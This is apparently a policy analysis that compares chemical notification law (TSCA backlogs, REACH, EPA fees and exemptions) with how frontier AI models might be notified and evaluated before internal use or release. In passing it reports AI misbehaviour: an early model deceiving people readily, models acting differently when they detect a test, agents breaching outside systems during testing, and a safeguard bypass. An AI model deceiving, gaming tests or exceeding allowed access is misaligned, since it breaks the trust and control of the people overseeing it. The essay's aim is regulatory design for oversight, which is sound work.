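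In 2026 Congress considered making it harder for the EPA to act on missing information. The dispute began over whether missing data causes the long delays in reviews. Engler, speaking for the industry coalition, told senators that it mostly doesn't. Engler said some companies send poor notices or add information late, but even notices with many toxicity studies and full descriptions of worker protection wait in the queue.

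Engler also argued that tests rarely change the outcome. By this account, the EPA restricts any chemical that isn't low hazard for both health and the environment, however much data the company provides. A company that pays for a study showing a moderate hazard waits just as long and gets the same restrictions as it would without the study, and companies have responded by not testing.

In a transcript published by Bergeson & Campbell, a critic of the House draft gave the opposite account, saying that many delays occurred because the EPA had to wait for manufacturers to send more information. The EPA has remarked that most notices lack necessary detail, which supports the critic. Engler draws on clients' cases and gives no figures comparing well-documented notices with poorly documented ones. Both sides may be partly right, since a notice can include excellent toxicity studies and still contain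 little information about what happens at a customer's factory.

Either way, the proposed cure would go well beyond delays. The draft from the House Energy and Commerce Committee would make three changes to the EPA's power to issue orders:

- The EPA could treat a possible risk as grounds for an order only if the risk was "more likely than not" to occur.
- Insufficient information would no longer justify an order by itself. The EPA would also have to find either a probable risk or substantial production and exposure.
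- The word "shall" would become "may", so the EPA could decide not to issue an order even when it had the grounds.

The second change would restore the structure of the law before 2016. Stephenson described that law as requiring the EPA to have both a lack of information and a sign of risk or heavy exposure. The first change would set a higher bar than the pre-2016 law did.

Suppose the EPA's reviewers have no test data on a chemical but know that some similar chemicals damage the liver, and they think there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that it poses an unreasonable risk. The law doesn't use percentages, but today they could clearly say that the chemical "may" present such a risk, and order a test. Under the House draft they couldn't call the risk more likely than not, so they could order the test that might settle the question only if exposure was substantial. They might not be able to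 call the chemical "not likely" to present a risk either.

Freedhoff raised this problem about similar wording in the Senate draft. She warned that without the data the EPA believes it needs, the agency might be unable to make the new finding, and might then be unable to pursue the missing data. She asked Congress to find out how the EPA would interpret the wording before enacting it.

Her objection is convincing. A high standard of proof makes sense for a permanent ban, but a demand for information should require much less proof, because it is meant to find out whether there is a problem. Engler's complaint deserves a different remedy. If the EPA restricts well-tested and untested chemicals alike, Congress could tell it to relax the restrictions when good data shows that the remaining risk is small. Companies would then have a reason to do the testing that the proposed standard would discourage.

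### What AI developers have to hand over

California's SB 53 resembles a PMN in that it requires disclosure without specifying any tests, so the developer decides which skills to test and how thoroughly. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new frontier model, such as its release date, supported languages and output types, and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, report the results and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. Large developers also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

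The EU AI Act requires more information. The provider of a general-purpose model must document the model's architecture, size, training process, training data, compute and energy use, and give the file to the Commission's AI Office on request. For a model with systemic risk, the file must also describe the evaluations and their results, along with any attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The Act requires standardised test methods that reflect the state of the art but doesn't specify any, so a company can't look up a required pathogen test the way it can look up the 28-day study in REACH.

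Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples often show whether a model scored 20 percent, for example, because it lacks a skill, because it refused to answer, or because the marking software misread its answers.

Most of what the public learns about a model's risks comes from a system card, a report that the developer publishes around the time of release. Developers have sometimes released models without one. Google released what it called an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.

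When there is a card, it may describe a different version from the one on sale. In 2025 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic changed the model before release, so Apollo's results didn't describe the version customers received. The EPA and the Commission had the same problem with their 144 chemicals, because the EPA predicted the toxicity of pure substances while European laboratories tested the products as sold, including impurities. The EPA concluded that when it orders tests, it should consider checking the purity of the commercial chemical, which may differ from a research sample. AI developers should likewise specify in the notice exactly which version each evaluator tested and what changed afterwards.

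Outside evaluators also work under tight limits. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, called its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 preliminary. It had little time and used only simple supporting software, and it expected more effort to produce higher scores. A low score from a hurried test is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, even though a high score is good evidence that it has the skill. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

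Even a well-designed test leaves some risk unmeasured. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 attempts to get help with a pathogen and the model never gives a harmful answer. At 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 3 divided by the number of attempts. If people made 100,000 similar attempts in a year, up to 1,000 could succeed. To lower the limit to 0.01 percent, the evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. The calculation also rests on the doubtful assumption that the test questions are a fair sample of what determined people will try. A notice that reports only "no harmful responses" is therefore much less informative than one that also gives the number of attempts and how the evaluator chose them.

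### Fixed tests or questions case by case

An AI regulator could copy REACH and require the same tests for every model that needs a notice, or copy the EPA and ask for more data only when something looks wrong.

**A fixed set** of tests lets officials compare models and lets developers know in advance what they have to do. It also removes the advantage that a PMN gives to companies that don't test. But the base set shows that a fixed list can overlook whole categories of harm. AI developers can also train their models to do well on a test once they know it, which a chemical company can't do with a molecule.

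**Case-by-case requests** suit unusual products and avoid unnecessary work. After the joint study, the EPA thought that targeted tests might cost less than a standard set. But this approach needs experienced staff who can recognise what is missing, and each request can lead to a dispute. The Commission rejected the approach partly because so many national authorities would have had to make the same judgements.

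In Europe, a single AI Office now supervises general-purpose AI models, so there is less need for a common set of tests. The office could develop the kind of expertise that the EPA had in the 1990s. In the United States, California and New York each have their own frontier AI law, so they have more reason to agree on common tests.

Testing time is a weaker objection to fixed tests for AI than for chemicals. At the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works hearing, Senator Cramer cited an industry estimate that a single new chip-making chemical can need up to 15 years of testing. Evaluators can run many AI tests in days because they don't have to wait for health effects to appear in animals. Measuring how much a model helps real people takes longer, so a regulator could reserve those studies for models whose quicker results are worrying.

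It would probably be best to require a short, fixed set of information in every notice and let the regulator ask for more. Each notice would state the training compute, describe the training data, and report test results on a few dangerous skills, along with the number of attempts, sample transcripts, the time spent and the version tested. The regulator would keep some test questions secret and replace them regularly. It could order further tests on reasonable suspicion, without having to show that harm was more likely than not.

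The Commission's one-way rule for predictions would fit well here. The regulator could ask for a more thorough test if a model's close relatives are good at designing pathogens, but a developer couldn't skip the core tests because a relative is harmless.

The regulator also has to decide what to do when a developer leaves something out. Under a notification rule, it could refuse to start the waiting period until the core is complete, as the EPA can with a PMN. If the developer can't measure something, the regulator should accept the notice, record the gap publicly and assume the worse answer until somebody has better evidence. But it must be willing to change that assumption when good results arrive, or AI developers will learn, as Engler's clients say they did, that testing isn't worth the money.

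## How many notices an agency can review

Better data helps only if agency staff have time to read it. The reporting trigger determines how many notices arrive, and what the law requires the agency to do with each one largely determines how long a review takes. When staff can't keep up, a company that needs approval has to wait, but if the law lets a product go ahead once the review deadline passes, the public bears the risk that nobody has reviewed it.

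TSCA has worked both ways, with the same trigger and the same 90 days.

### When the 90 days run out

Before 2016, the EPA formally assessed about a fifth of new chemicals, by Freedhoff's account. Congress ended the automatic go-ahead that year, and the agency began making a finding on every notice. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in workload.

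Congress doesn't seem to have expected it. Freedhoff, who worked on the amendments as a congressional aide, recalls the EPA advising that the changes would just write its existing practice into law. Some of the agency's reviewers had heard the same thing and were shocked by the final text.

The share of notices that need a finding rose fivefold, but the number of findings rose by only about 30 percent because companies filed far fewer notices. They filed about 700 premanufacture notices a year in 2013 and 2014, and a fifth of those, or about 140, would have needed a finding. In fiscal year 2024, the EPA made 182 findings. Each finding may take longer than it used to, since the EPA now looks at foreseeable uses of a chemical as well as the ones its maker intends.

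The reviews run very late. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) looked at the premanufacture reviews the EPA completed each year from 2017. The best year was 2019, when 14 percent finished within 90 days. In the first months of 2022 none did, and 90 percent took more than 180 days. One in ten notices submitted in 2018 was still under review in May 2022.

Officially, though, the EPA missed almost no deadlines, because its rules let a company "voluntarily" suspend the 90-day review period, and the agency obtained suspensions in almost every case. If a company refused, the EPA would have to decide with the information it had, and would probably impose a tight restriction or ban production until the company did more tests. The EPA can also extend the period on its own, but it has to publish its reasons, and a company can challenge them in court. Between the amendments and early 2023, it did this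 once, after a government shutdown.

The refund that the EPA owes for a missed deadline is therefore not much of a threat. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the EPA must issue any order over missing information or a possible risk at least 45 days before the review period ends. Unless someone pauses the review period, the agency has only about half of the 90 days to decide on most chemicals.

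An AI law could avoid this fiction by pausing the review clock only while the regulator is waiting for something specific from the developer. The agency should also have to publish how long each review took from the day the notice arrived, including pauses.

### Half the filings, the same queue

The EPA publishes how many notices it receives and completes each year, and the size of the queue can be calculated from those numbers. The table covers premanufacture notices and similar notices for significant new uses and genetically modified microbes. "Completed" includes notices that companies withdrew, which were about a fifth of the total.

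| Fiscal year | Received | Completed | Cleared without restrictions | Waiting at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 80 | 423 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 42 | 574 |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 267 | 374 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 177 | 249 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 79 | 302 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 34 | 384 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 20 | 439 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 40 | 415 |

Companies filed fewer than half as many notices in 2024 as in 2017, but the queue was almost exactly as long. At its 2024 pace, the EPA would need nearly two years to clear the queue even if companies filed no new notices.

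The EPA had 539 cases under review in August 2025, including exemption applications. That total was 584 in January 2026 and 571 on 1 June, according to Duvall and colleagues, who expect reviews to keep running late. The American Chemistry Council counted 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May. Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had been waiting for more than a year.

There is some evidence of improvement, though part of it is weaker than it sounds. Bergeson & Campbell notes that the 18 premanufacture notices the EPA both received and decided in fiscal year 2025 waited less than six months on average, against several years for notices in general. But that average leaves out notices received in 2025 that were still undecided when the fiscal year ended, so it could only include waits of less than twelve months.

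### Why the reviews are late

EPA officials mostly blame a staff shortage. The office that runs TSCA had about 300 staff in July 2018 and 305 in fiscal year 2022, when it estimated it needed 374. The shortage was worse among specialists. In June 2022 the New Chemicals Division had only two human health assessors, whom it needs to complete reviews. A reorganisation in October 2020 had moved about 15 percent of the staff who reviewed new chemicals to work on existing ones.

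Freedhoff told Congress early in the Biden administration that the new chemicals programme had about half the resources it needed, and said in March 2026 that this was still largely true. The TSCA staff had grown to roughly 360 by the end of that administration, but then lost about 40 people in a year. The wider chemicals and pesticides office lost 8 of its 16 division directors. New reviewers need long training from experienced colleagues like those who have left.

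Staffing alone doesn't explain the numbers in the table, however. The office was about the same size in 2019, when it completed 402 notices, as in 2022, when it completed 147. One difference is that it cleared two-thirds of the 2019 notices without restrictions and less than a quarter of the 2022 ones. Clearing a notice requires only a short public statement, while imposing restrictions requires an order, which the company usually signs, and then in most cases a significant new use rule to bind everyone else.

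This gives some support to Engler, who blames unclear legal terms, above all "may present an unreasonable risk". If these terms are loose enough for one administration to clear most chemicals and the next to restrict most of them, they also let each administration decide how much work a notice involves. But the division lost its assessors in the same years that it became stricter, so we can't separate the effects of staffing and strictness using these figures. They do suggest that staff matter even under a strict approach, because completions rose by almost half between 2023 and 2024, after the office had grown, and most still ended in restrictions.

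The EPA reviews notices for genetically modified microbes under the same law and with the same 90-day deadline. In most years since 2017, it finished at least 73 percent of them on time, and it found almost all of the microbes unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. This suggests that the agency can meet the deadline when the answer is usually easy. It isn't proof, because the EPA gets only a few dozen of these notices a year and has a separate review process for them.

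Late and incomplete information is the third explanation. The EPA studied 94 reviews that it revised after companies sent more information, and found that one review could be revised several times, adding months. In the first ten months of fiscal year 2025, 103 of the 457 risk assessments it completed were rework, a category that also includes revisions prompted by new questions from the EPA's own staff. On 1 August 2025, 61 of the 427 notices in the queue were waiting for information from the company, 72 were waiting for the company to sign an order, and the remaining two-thirds were waiting for the EPA.

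The auditors have added a fourth explanation, poor management. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) found that the division didn't follow most of 13 standard practices for running a federal programme. The division's draft strategic plan, for example, set five goals but didn't list the resources each would need. GAO also interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 16 reported delays. The causes they gave included too few EPA staff and too little expertise, and the EPA agrees with them on this, although Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, presents the auditors as siding with manufacturers against the agency.

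Better management can help with the simpler cases. Reviewers used to work through the parts of an application in a fixed order, and usually didn't contact the company about an apparent typing error until they had finished. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports that the EPA has appointed team leads and now calls applicants early. The EPA says it worked through its backlog of low volume exemptions "using existing resources", and the number of exemption applications under review fell from 140 to 107 between March and July 2025. Over the same four months, the queue of full notices grew from 427 to 436. The agency may have become more efficient, or it may have moved staff from full notices to exemptions.

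Most of the delay probably comes from too few specialists and too much work per finding, with late information making both worse. A legislature that estimates the cost of an AI law only by counting likely filings would repeat the mistake Congress made in 2016. It also needs to estimate how many days each filing will take and how much that depends on who is in charge.

### Who pays for the reviewers

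Congress expected the chemical industry to pay part of the cost of running TSCA. The EPA may collect up to 25 percent of that annual cost or $25 million, whichever is lower, according to Schmidt's article for the Environmental Law Institute. The EPA requested $124.2 million for the programme for fiscal year 2023, and the cap would be about a fifth of that amount.

The EPA has often collected less than the cap. GAO reports that the 2018 fee rule brought in only about 13 percent of the programme's costs, and the EPA considered that cost estimate artificially low. Congress kept the programme's funding roughly level for the first six years after the amendments.

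An agency that falls behind in one programme can also lose money it needs for another. The EPA earns much more in fees from evaluating existing chemicals than from any other activity, and it can charge for an evaluation only after publishing its final scope. In March 2026 Freedhoff said that five of those scopes were nine months overdue and that the EPA hadn't yet published drafts. Duvall and colleagues reported that by June the agency had lost the chance to collect fees from the makers of five chemicals before its fee authority was due to expire.

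The power to charge fees expires too, unless Congress renews it. It was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but the temporary spending law that Bergeson describes extended it to 11 December. Congress set the original expiry date to give itself a reason to check whether the law was working. The date also gave companies that wanted changes to the reviews themselves a chance to seek them in the fee renewal bill. The House and Senate drafts both grew out of that renewal.

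An AI regulator shouldn't have to renegotiate its powers every few years to pay its staff. A legislature can schedule a review of the law without making the fees expire on the same day.

High fees would be less of a problem for frontier AI than for chemicals, because a chemical may never earn back the cost of its notice. If an AI regulator cost $100 million a year and received 20 filings, it could recover its costs by charging $5 million for each. That would be 5 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, but far too much for a small company with a specialised biological model. The fee would therefore have to depend on the developer's size, even if the duty to file didn't.

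### Three teams and twenty models

Suppose an AI agency has three review teams, and each takes 90 days to review a model. Each team can finish about four reviews a year, so the agency can finish about 12. If developers file 20 notices a year, the backlog grows by about eight a year.

At the end of the first year, a developer that files a notice has eight models ahead of it and waits eight months for the agency to start its review. After three years, it has 24 models ahead of it and waits two years. A two-year wait would amount to a ban under an approval rule, because competitors would have overtaken the model long before the agency opened the file. Under a notification rule, all 20 models go on sale each year, and the agency has to choose which 12 to examine.

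The table shows some ways to change the result, along with one common way to make it worse.

| Change | Filings a year | Reviews a year | Backlog after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 24 |
| A higher threshold halves the filings | 10 | 12 | None |
| Twelve of the 20 models get a 20-day review | 20 | 20 | None |
| Fees pay for two more teams | 20 | 20 | None |
| Outside evaluators cut the agency's work to 60 days per model | 20 | 18 | 6 |
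| Late information adds 30 days to half of the reviews | 20 | 10 | 30 |

**A higher threshold** is the easiest change and leaves the agency some spare time, but the agency receives no notice of ten of the models. If the number of large models then doubles, the agency will have a backlog again.

**Tiers** allow the agency to review all 20 models. Eight full reviews and twelve short ones take 960 days of work, and three teams have 1,095 days between them. But this depends on sorting the models correctly at the start. If four of the twelve models turn out to need a full review after their short one, the work rises to 1,320 days and the agency falls behind again. The Senate draft's tiers for new chemicals depend on the same kind of early judgement.

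**Fees** can pay for more review teams only as long as the agency can hire people for them. If a team costs $3 million a year, five teams cost $15 million, or $750,000 for each of 20 filings. But the EPA's experience suggests money isn't enough. In 2022 Congress let its chemicals office hire up to 25 scientists outside the normal civil service rules, and the office hired none that year because it hadn't finished the paperwork. An AI agency would also be competing for staff with the companies it reviews, which can pay far more.

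In this example, outside evaluators save the agency only some of its review time, because it still has to read their work and make a decision. The queue would keep growing unless the evaluators cut the agency's time to about 54 days per model.

An agency with just enough capacity to review an average year's notices would still have a queue. AI companies often release models in response to a rival's release, so notices would arrive in bunches, and reviewers who were idle in March couldn't use that time on notices that arrived in May. It would be sensible to fund more capacity than an average year requires.

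### How many models would there be?

An agency's workload would depend on how many models cross the threshold. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI forecast that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from roughly 30 by 2027 to more than 200 by 2030. That would mean at least 170 new models in about three years, or about 57 a year. At 90 days per review, the agency in the example would need about 14 teams.

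So far the number has grown more slowly. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch's list had only three by May 2026, so reaching 30 by 2027 would take a tenfold increase in at most 20 months. The list may be missing some models, because developers rarely publish their training compute. But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, which suggests that part of the shortfall is real. Developers have found ways to improve their models besides larger training runs.

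The lower European threshold better shows how fast a category can grow. GPT-4 crossed it in March 2023, and more than 30 models had done so by June 2025, an average of 13 or 14 a year. Three teams would already have been slightly behind at that rate, and most of the models came late in the period, when the rate was higher than the average.

These counts also leave out updates. If every frontier model got three updates a year and each needed a full review, the workload would be four times as large. A one-page notice for minor updates would spare the review teams most of that work.

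### What the AI agencies have now

In the United States, CAISI would probably review the notices. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and says this isn't enough to assess models reliably and systematically. It asks for at least $100 million a year. The same figure appears in a proposal from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, and in the original draft of a bipartisan House bill. For comparison, the EPA requested $75.5 million for TSCA in fiscal year 2022, which had to cover existing chemicals as well as new ones.

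Companies currently submit models to CAISI voluntarily, so it has no statutory queue or deadline. The government can still act suddenly, as it did on 12 June 2026, when it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and, according to Third Way, alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. A better-funded reviewer would at least have had records on the model and staff familiar with it, though it might not have prevented the suspension.

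The EU's AI Office is larger, with more than 125 staff according to the European Commission. Only some of them supervise general-purpose models, while many work on other parts of the AI Act or on promoting European AI. A developer that notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk can release it without waiting for an answer, so if the office falls behind, companies will hardly notice and unread reports will pile up. Serious gaps in those reports could then go undetected. ECHA found such gaps in most of the REACH registrations it eventually checked.

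An approval rule at least makes a shortage of reviewers visible, because companies waiting for approval complain. Under a notification rule, the law should require the agency to publish how many notices it received, how many it read before release and how many it never examined.

### Borrowed reviewers

Both the EPA and AI companies already use outside reviewers, but in quite different ways. EPA contractors draft much of a new chemical's risk assessment, including the reports on hazard and exposure. They work for the agency, but only government staff may write rules or guidance.

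The Senate draft's accredited assessors would instead work for the company that wants a quicker review, though the EPA would still make the finding. They might reduce rework, because an experienced assessor would see that a notice lacked details about a customer's factory before the EPA did. But a manufacturer might pick the assessor who asks the fewest questions. The EPA could withdraw an assessor's accreditation, but it would have to repeat some of the assessor's work to know when to do so.

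The FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, had a similar design when it was introduced in July 2026. The government would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, and AI developers would pay them. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Third Way warns that auditors paid by the companies they audit could become rubber stamps. It also points out that the bill would not require any auditor or official to decide, before a model's release, whether it should be released.

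The evaluators who have worked inside AI companies since October 2026 have more access and less authority. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

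METR's policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest in the Senate draft. But an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access also has a conflict, because it could lose that access, and either company could end a voluntary arrangement. The Senate draft is stronger on this point because the regulator would accredit the assessor.

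An embedded evaluator writes for the public, and the company may remove some of the text. An assessor's work on a chemical, by contrast, would presumably reach the EPA in full, though outsiders would see only what the company hadn't claimed as confidential. A regulator needs the full version to decide on a notice, so an AI law should require the evaluator to send the regulator an unredacted copy.

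None of this creates many new reviewers. METR is on both companies' lists, and the other experienced evaluators are also small organisations. If a law sent them 20 models a year, the queue might move from the agency to the evaluators.

The best arrangement would combine parts of each. Developers would pay the agency a fee, and the agency would choose and pay the evaluator, as the EPA does with its contractors. The evaluator would work inside the company while the model was still in training and publish its report with narrow redactions. Developers would pay about as much as they would to hire their own auditor, and would lose only the ability to choose a lenient one.

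## When the notice is due: before making, using or selling

An agency can place an evaluator inside a company during training only if it already knows that the model exists, and that depends on when the notice is due. A law could require notice before training, before the developer's own staff use the model, before customers get it, or within a set time of the model crossing a threshold. A developer that gives notice before training can only describe a plan, while one that gives notice just before release can describe a tested model but may already have been using it internally for months.

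### Before production or before sale

Under TSCA, the 90 days must pass before a company even makes the chemical for commercial purposes, whether or not it has a customer.

Before REACH, Europe instead required companies to notify the authorities before placing a new substance on the market. Under the 1992 version of its dangerous substances directive, notice was due 60 days before a company first supplied the substance to anyone else, or 30 days before if it supplied less than a tonne a year. Importing also counted as placing a substance on the market. But a company that made a substance in Europe and used all of it in its own plant never had to notify anyone, even if its workers were exposed to it every day. REACH closed that gap by requiring companies to register what they make as well as what they import.

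The European due date did have an advantage. Regulators can more easily demand an expensive study from a company that is about to earn money from a chemical than from one that files with the EPA and may never make it.

The closest AI equivalent of "before manufacture" is after the developer has trained a model but before it puts the model to use. "Before training" is a weaker match, even though training is how a developer makes a model, because a chemical company that files a premanufacture notice has usually already made the substance in a laboratory and knows its structure.

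### What a laboratory may do first

Chemists can work in this order because TSCA has a research exemption. A company can make a new chemical for research without telling the EPA, if it meets these conditions in the eCFR:

- It makes no more than the research reasonably needs.
- A "technically qualified individual", whose education or experience is enough to understand the risks, uses the chemical or directly supervises its use.
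- The company reviews what it knows about the health risks and warns the researchers who work with the chemical, including those at other organisations it supplies.
- It keeps records for five years. If it makes more than 100 kilograms a year, these must show what the chemical is, how much it made and where the chemical went.

A laboratory that takes the precautions suited to a chemical of unknown toxicity can skip the review of health risks. The company generally loses the exemption if it uses any of the chemical for a commercial purpose other than research, though it may burn the leftovers as fuel or turn them into other chemicals.

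The test-marketing exemption is harder to get. The company has to apply and show that the trial won't present an unreasonable risk. It also has to set the limits on quantity, customers and time, state how many people could be exposed to the chemical, and explain how the trial differs from full-scale production. The EPA can attach restrictions to its approval.

A company that has been through a full review must file a notice of commencement within 30 days of first manufacturing the chemical. The notice gives the chemical's identity, the start date and the factory's address. The EPA then adds the chemical to the Inventory. Without this filing, the Inventory would fill up with chemicals that companies had reported and then abandoned. An AI regulator would similarly need to know which reported models were in use.

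### The dates in current AI law

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so the notice can be due before training begins.

California's SB 53 uses a later date. A frontier developer must publish its report before or when it deploys the model, that is, makes it available to a third party. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so California has something like a test-marketing exemption that needs no application. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also ties its report to deployment. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on regulation focused on developers writing and publishing safety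 frameworks. A framework describes how a company handles its models in general, and doesn't have to include notice to the regulator of a particular upcoming model.

The example model with 400 billion parameters shows how far apart these dates can be. Its main training run takes 65 days and passes the EU threshold on day 18. Suppose the developer settles its plans 30 days before training, finishes the later stages of training on day 110, gives the model to its staff that day and releases it on day 200.

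| Rule | Notice due | What the developer knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before training | Day −90 | Its provisional plans |
| EU, two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold | Day −16 | Planned compute and training data |
| 90 days before internal use | Day 20 | Early loss figures |
| EU, two weeks after the model crosses the threshold, if the developer hadn't foreseen it | Day 32 | Loss figures from half of the main run |
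| 90 days before release | Day 110 | A finished model and some test results |
| At release | Day 200 | Full test results and 90 days of experience inside the company |

The example model is too small for California's law, but a larger one could follow the same calendar.

With a 90-day wait before internal use, a developer that wanted to use a model as soon as it was finished would have to file the notice in the middle of the main training run, before there was a finished model to test. Chemical law can use a long wait because the molecule stays the same while the EPA reviews the notice. An AI law that required test results before internal use would have to set a much shorter wait or make the developer delay using a finished model.

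After the EU's early notice, companies that sign the code of practice also send the AI Office a full report on the model, normally by the time they put it on the market but up to 15 business days later in limited cases. The EU therefore already has a rough form of two-step filing, although neither step has to come before internal use. The Act's preamble says that a model shouldn't count as placed on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

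### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three major proposals for frontier AI from members of Congress. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main requirement and its timing | Who tests the model | How the government could stop it |
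|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards; the July version required a public report before or at deployment | Independent verification organisations | By blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | By refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Tests before internal or external deployment, and compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | By blocking release or issuing an emergency order to halt |

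**The FRONTIER Act** requires the least of developers before release. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July version, led jointly by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, also required large developers to undergo an annual audit and publish a framework covering how they decide on internal use. Officials could read a company's general policy before staff used a new model, but the report on that model might not come until release day. The July version's emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce also covered a model's development and internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90.

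The MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on 3 December, is a licensing bill. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Because approval would come before release, the regulator could examine a finished model, but a backlog at the agency would keep the developer from selling it. A company could also use the model internally for months before applying, unless another provision prevented it.

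**The SAFE AI Act** has the best timing of the three, because evaluators would test a model before anyone deployed it, inside or outside the company. It is also the only one with a Republican backer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

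Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, developers could train and replace several generations of models before September 2028. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but only against models that officials knew about. A brief notice needs no technical standards and hardly any staff, so the sponsors could reasonably require notices within weeks and tests later.

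### Models that stay inside the company

Events in 2026 have made it hard to believe that a model can do little harm before customers have it, which is the assumption behind release-based notice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI companies disclosed new incidents of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing. A notice on release day would have come too late for any harm done during those tests.

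The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). They wrote that companies haven't been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The signatories are campaigning for regulation, but the companies' own disclosures support their main point about when models should be examined.

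A developer might also never release its best model, but use it to trade shares, design drugs or build a stronger model. A law tied to release would then never require a notice for that model. A revenue test can also exempt such a developer. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 covered only frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dropped that minimum for its basic duties.

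A duty to file before internal use is harder to enforce than one tied to release. Customers and rivals can see a released model and may realize that the company hasn't filed a notice, but nobody outside the company sees internal use. The regulator would need access to usage records, help from embedded evaluators and protection for employees who report a violation. California's summaries of internal-use risk are due only every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. A developer on the three-month schedule could start using a dangerous model the day after sending a summary and not have to cover it in another for almost three months.

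The law would also have to define when internal use begins. Developers constantly run partly trained models to check whether training is working, and requiring a notice for each one would be unreasonable. TSCA's research exemption looks like a possible solution, but we need to check which of its conditions would work for AI.

Containment works best because a chemist can use it before anyone has measured a substance's toxicity, by treating the substance as if it could be toxic. A developer could similarly test a new model on computers cut off from the internet and the company's other systems, with somebody able to shut the model down. The condition would have to cover testing as well as ordinary work, since some of the 2026 incidents happened during tests.

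The quantity limit is harder to apply to AI. A research chemical stays in a few bottles, but a developer can run ten thousand copies of a model the day training ends. A limit on the number of copies or the total computing time might serve the same purpose. Supervision is also harder, because one qualified person can watch a colleague handle a flask but can't follow thousands of agents working at once. The duty to warn researchers is worth keeping, but it is less useful for AI because an agent with internet access can harm people who don't know about the experiment.

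The exemption's definition of research would cause the most trouble. TSCA lets a company use a new chemical, without reporting it first, in research on "such substance or another substance", including research to develop a product. If an AI law used the same words, it would exempt a developer that used an unreported model to design its successor, which is the internal use many people worry about most. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have CAISI monitor how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models.

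An AI law could use a narrower exemption. A developer could study a contained model without filing, but would have to file before using it for other work, such as writing code for the company's products, running its computer systems or building the next model. Some cases would still be unclear. For example, an engineer who asks a model to solve an old programming problem is testing it, but if they then copy the answer into a product, the model has done commercial work.

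Under REACH, a company that makes a new substance in larger amounts for product and process research can be exempt from registration for five years, but it has to tell ECHA what the substance is, roughly how much it will make and which customers will take part. ECHA can require that only the listed customers' staff handle the substance, in reasonably controlled conditions, and that it never reach the general public. A similar short filing for AI developers who want to study a powerful model at large scale would be better than an exemption without notice, like TSCA's, because the regulator would know about the work and could set conditions.

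### A wait before building the next model

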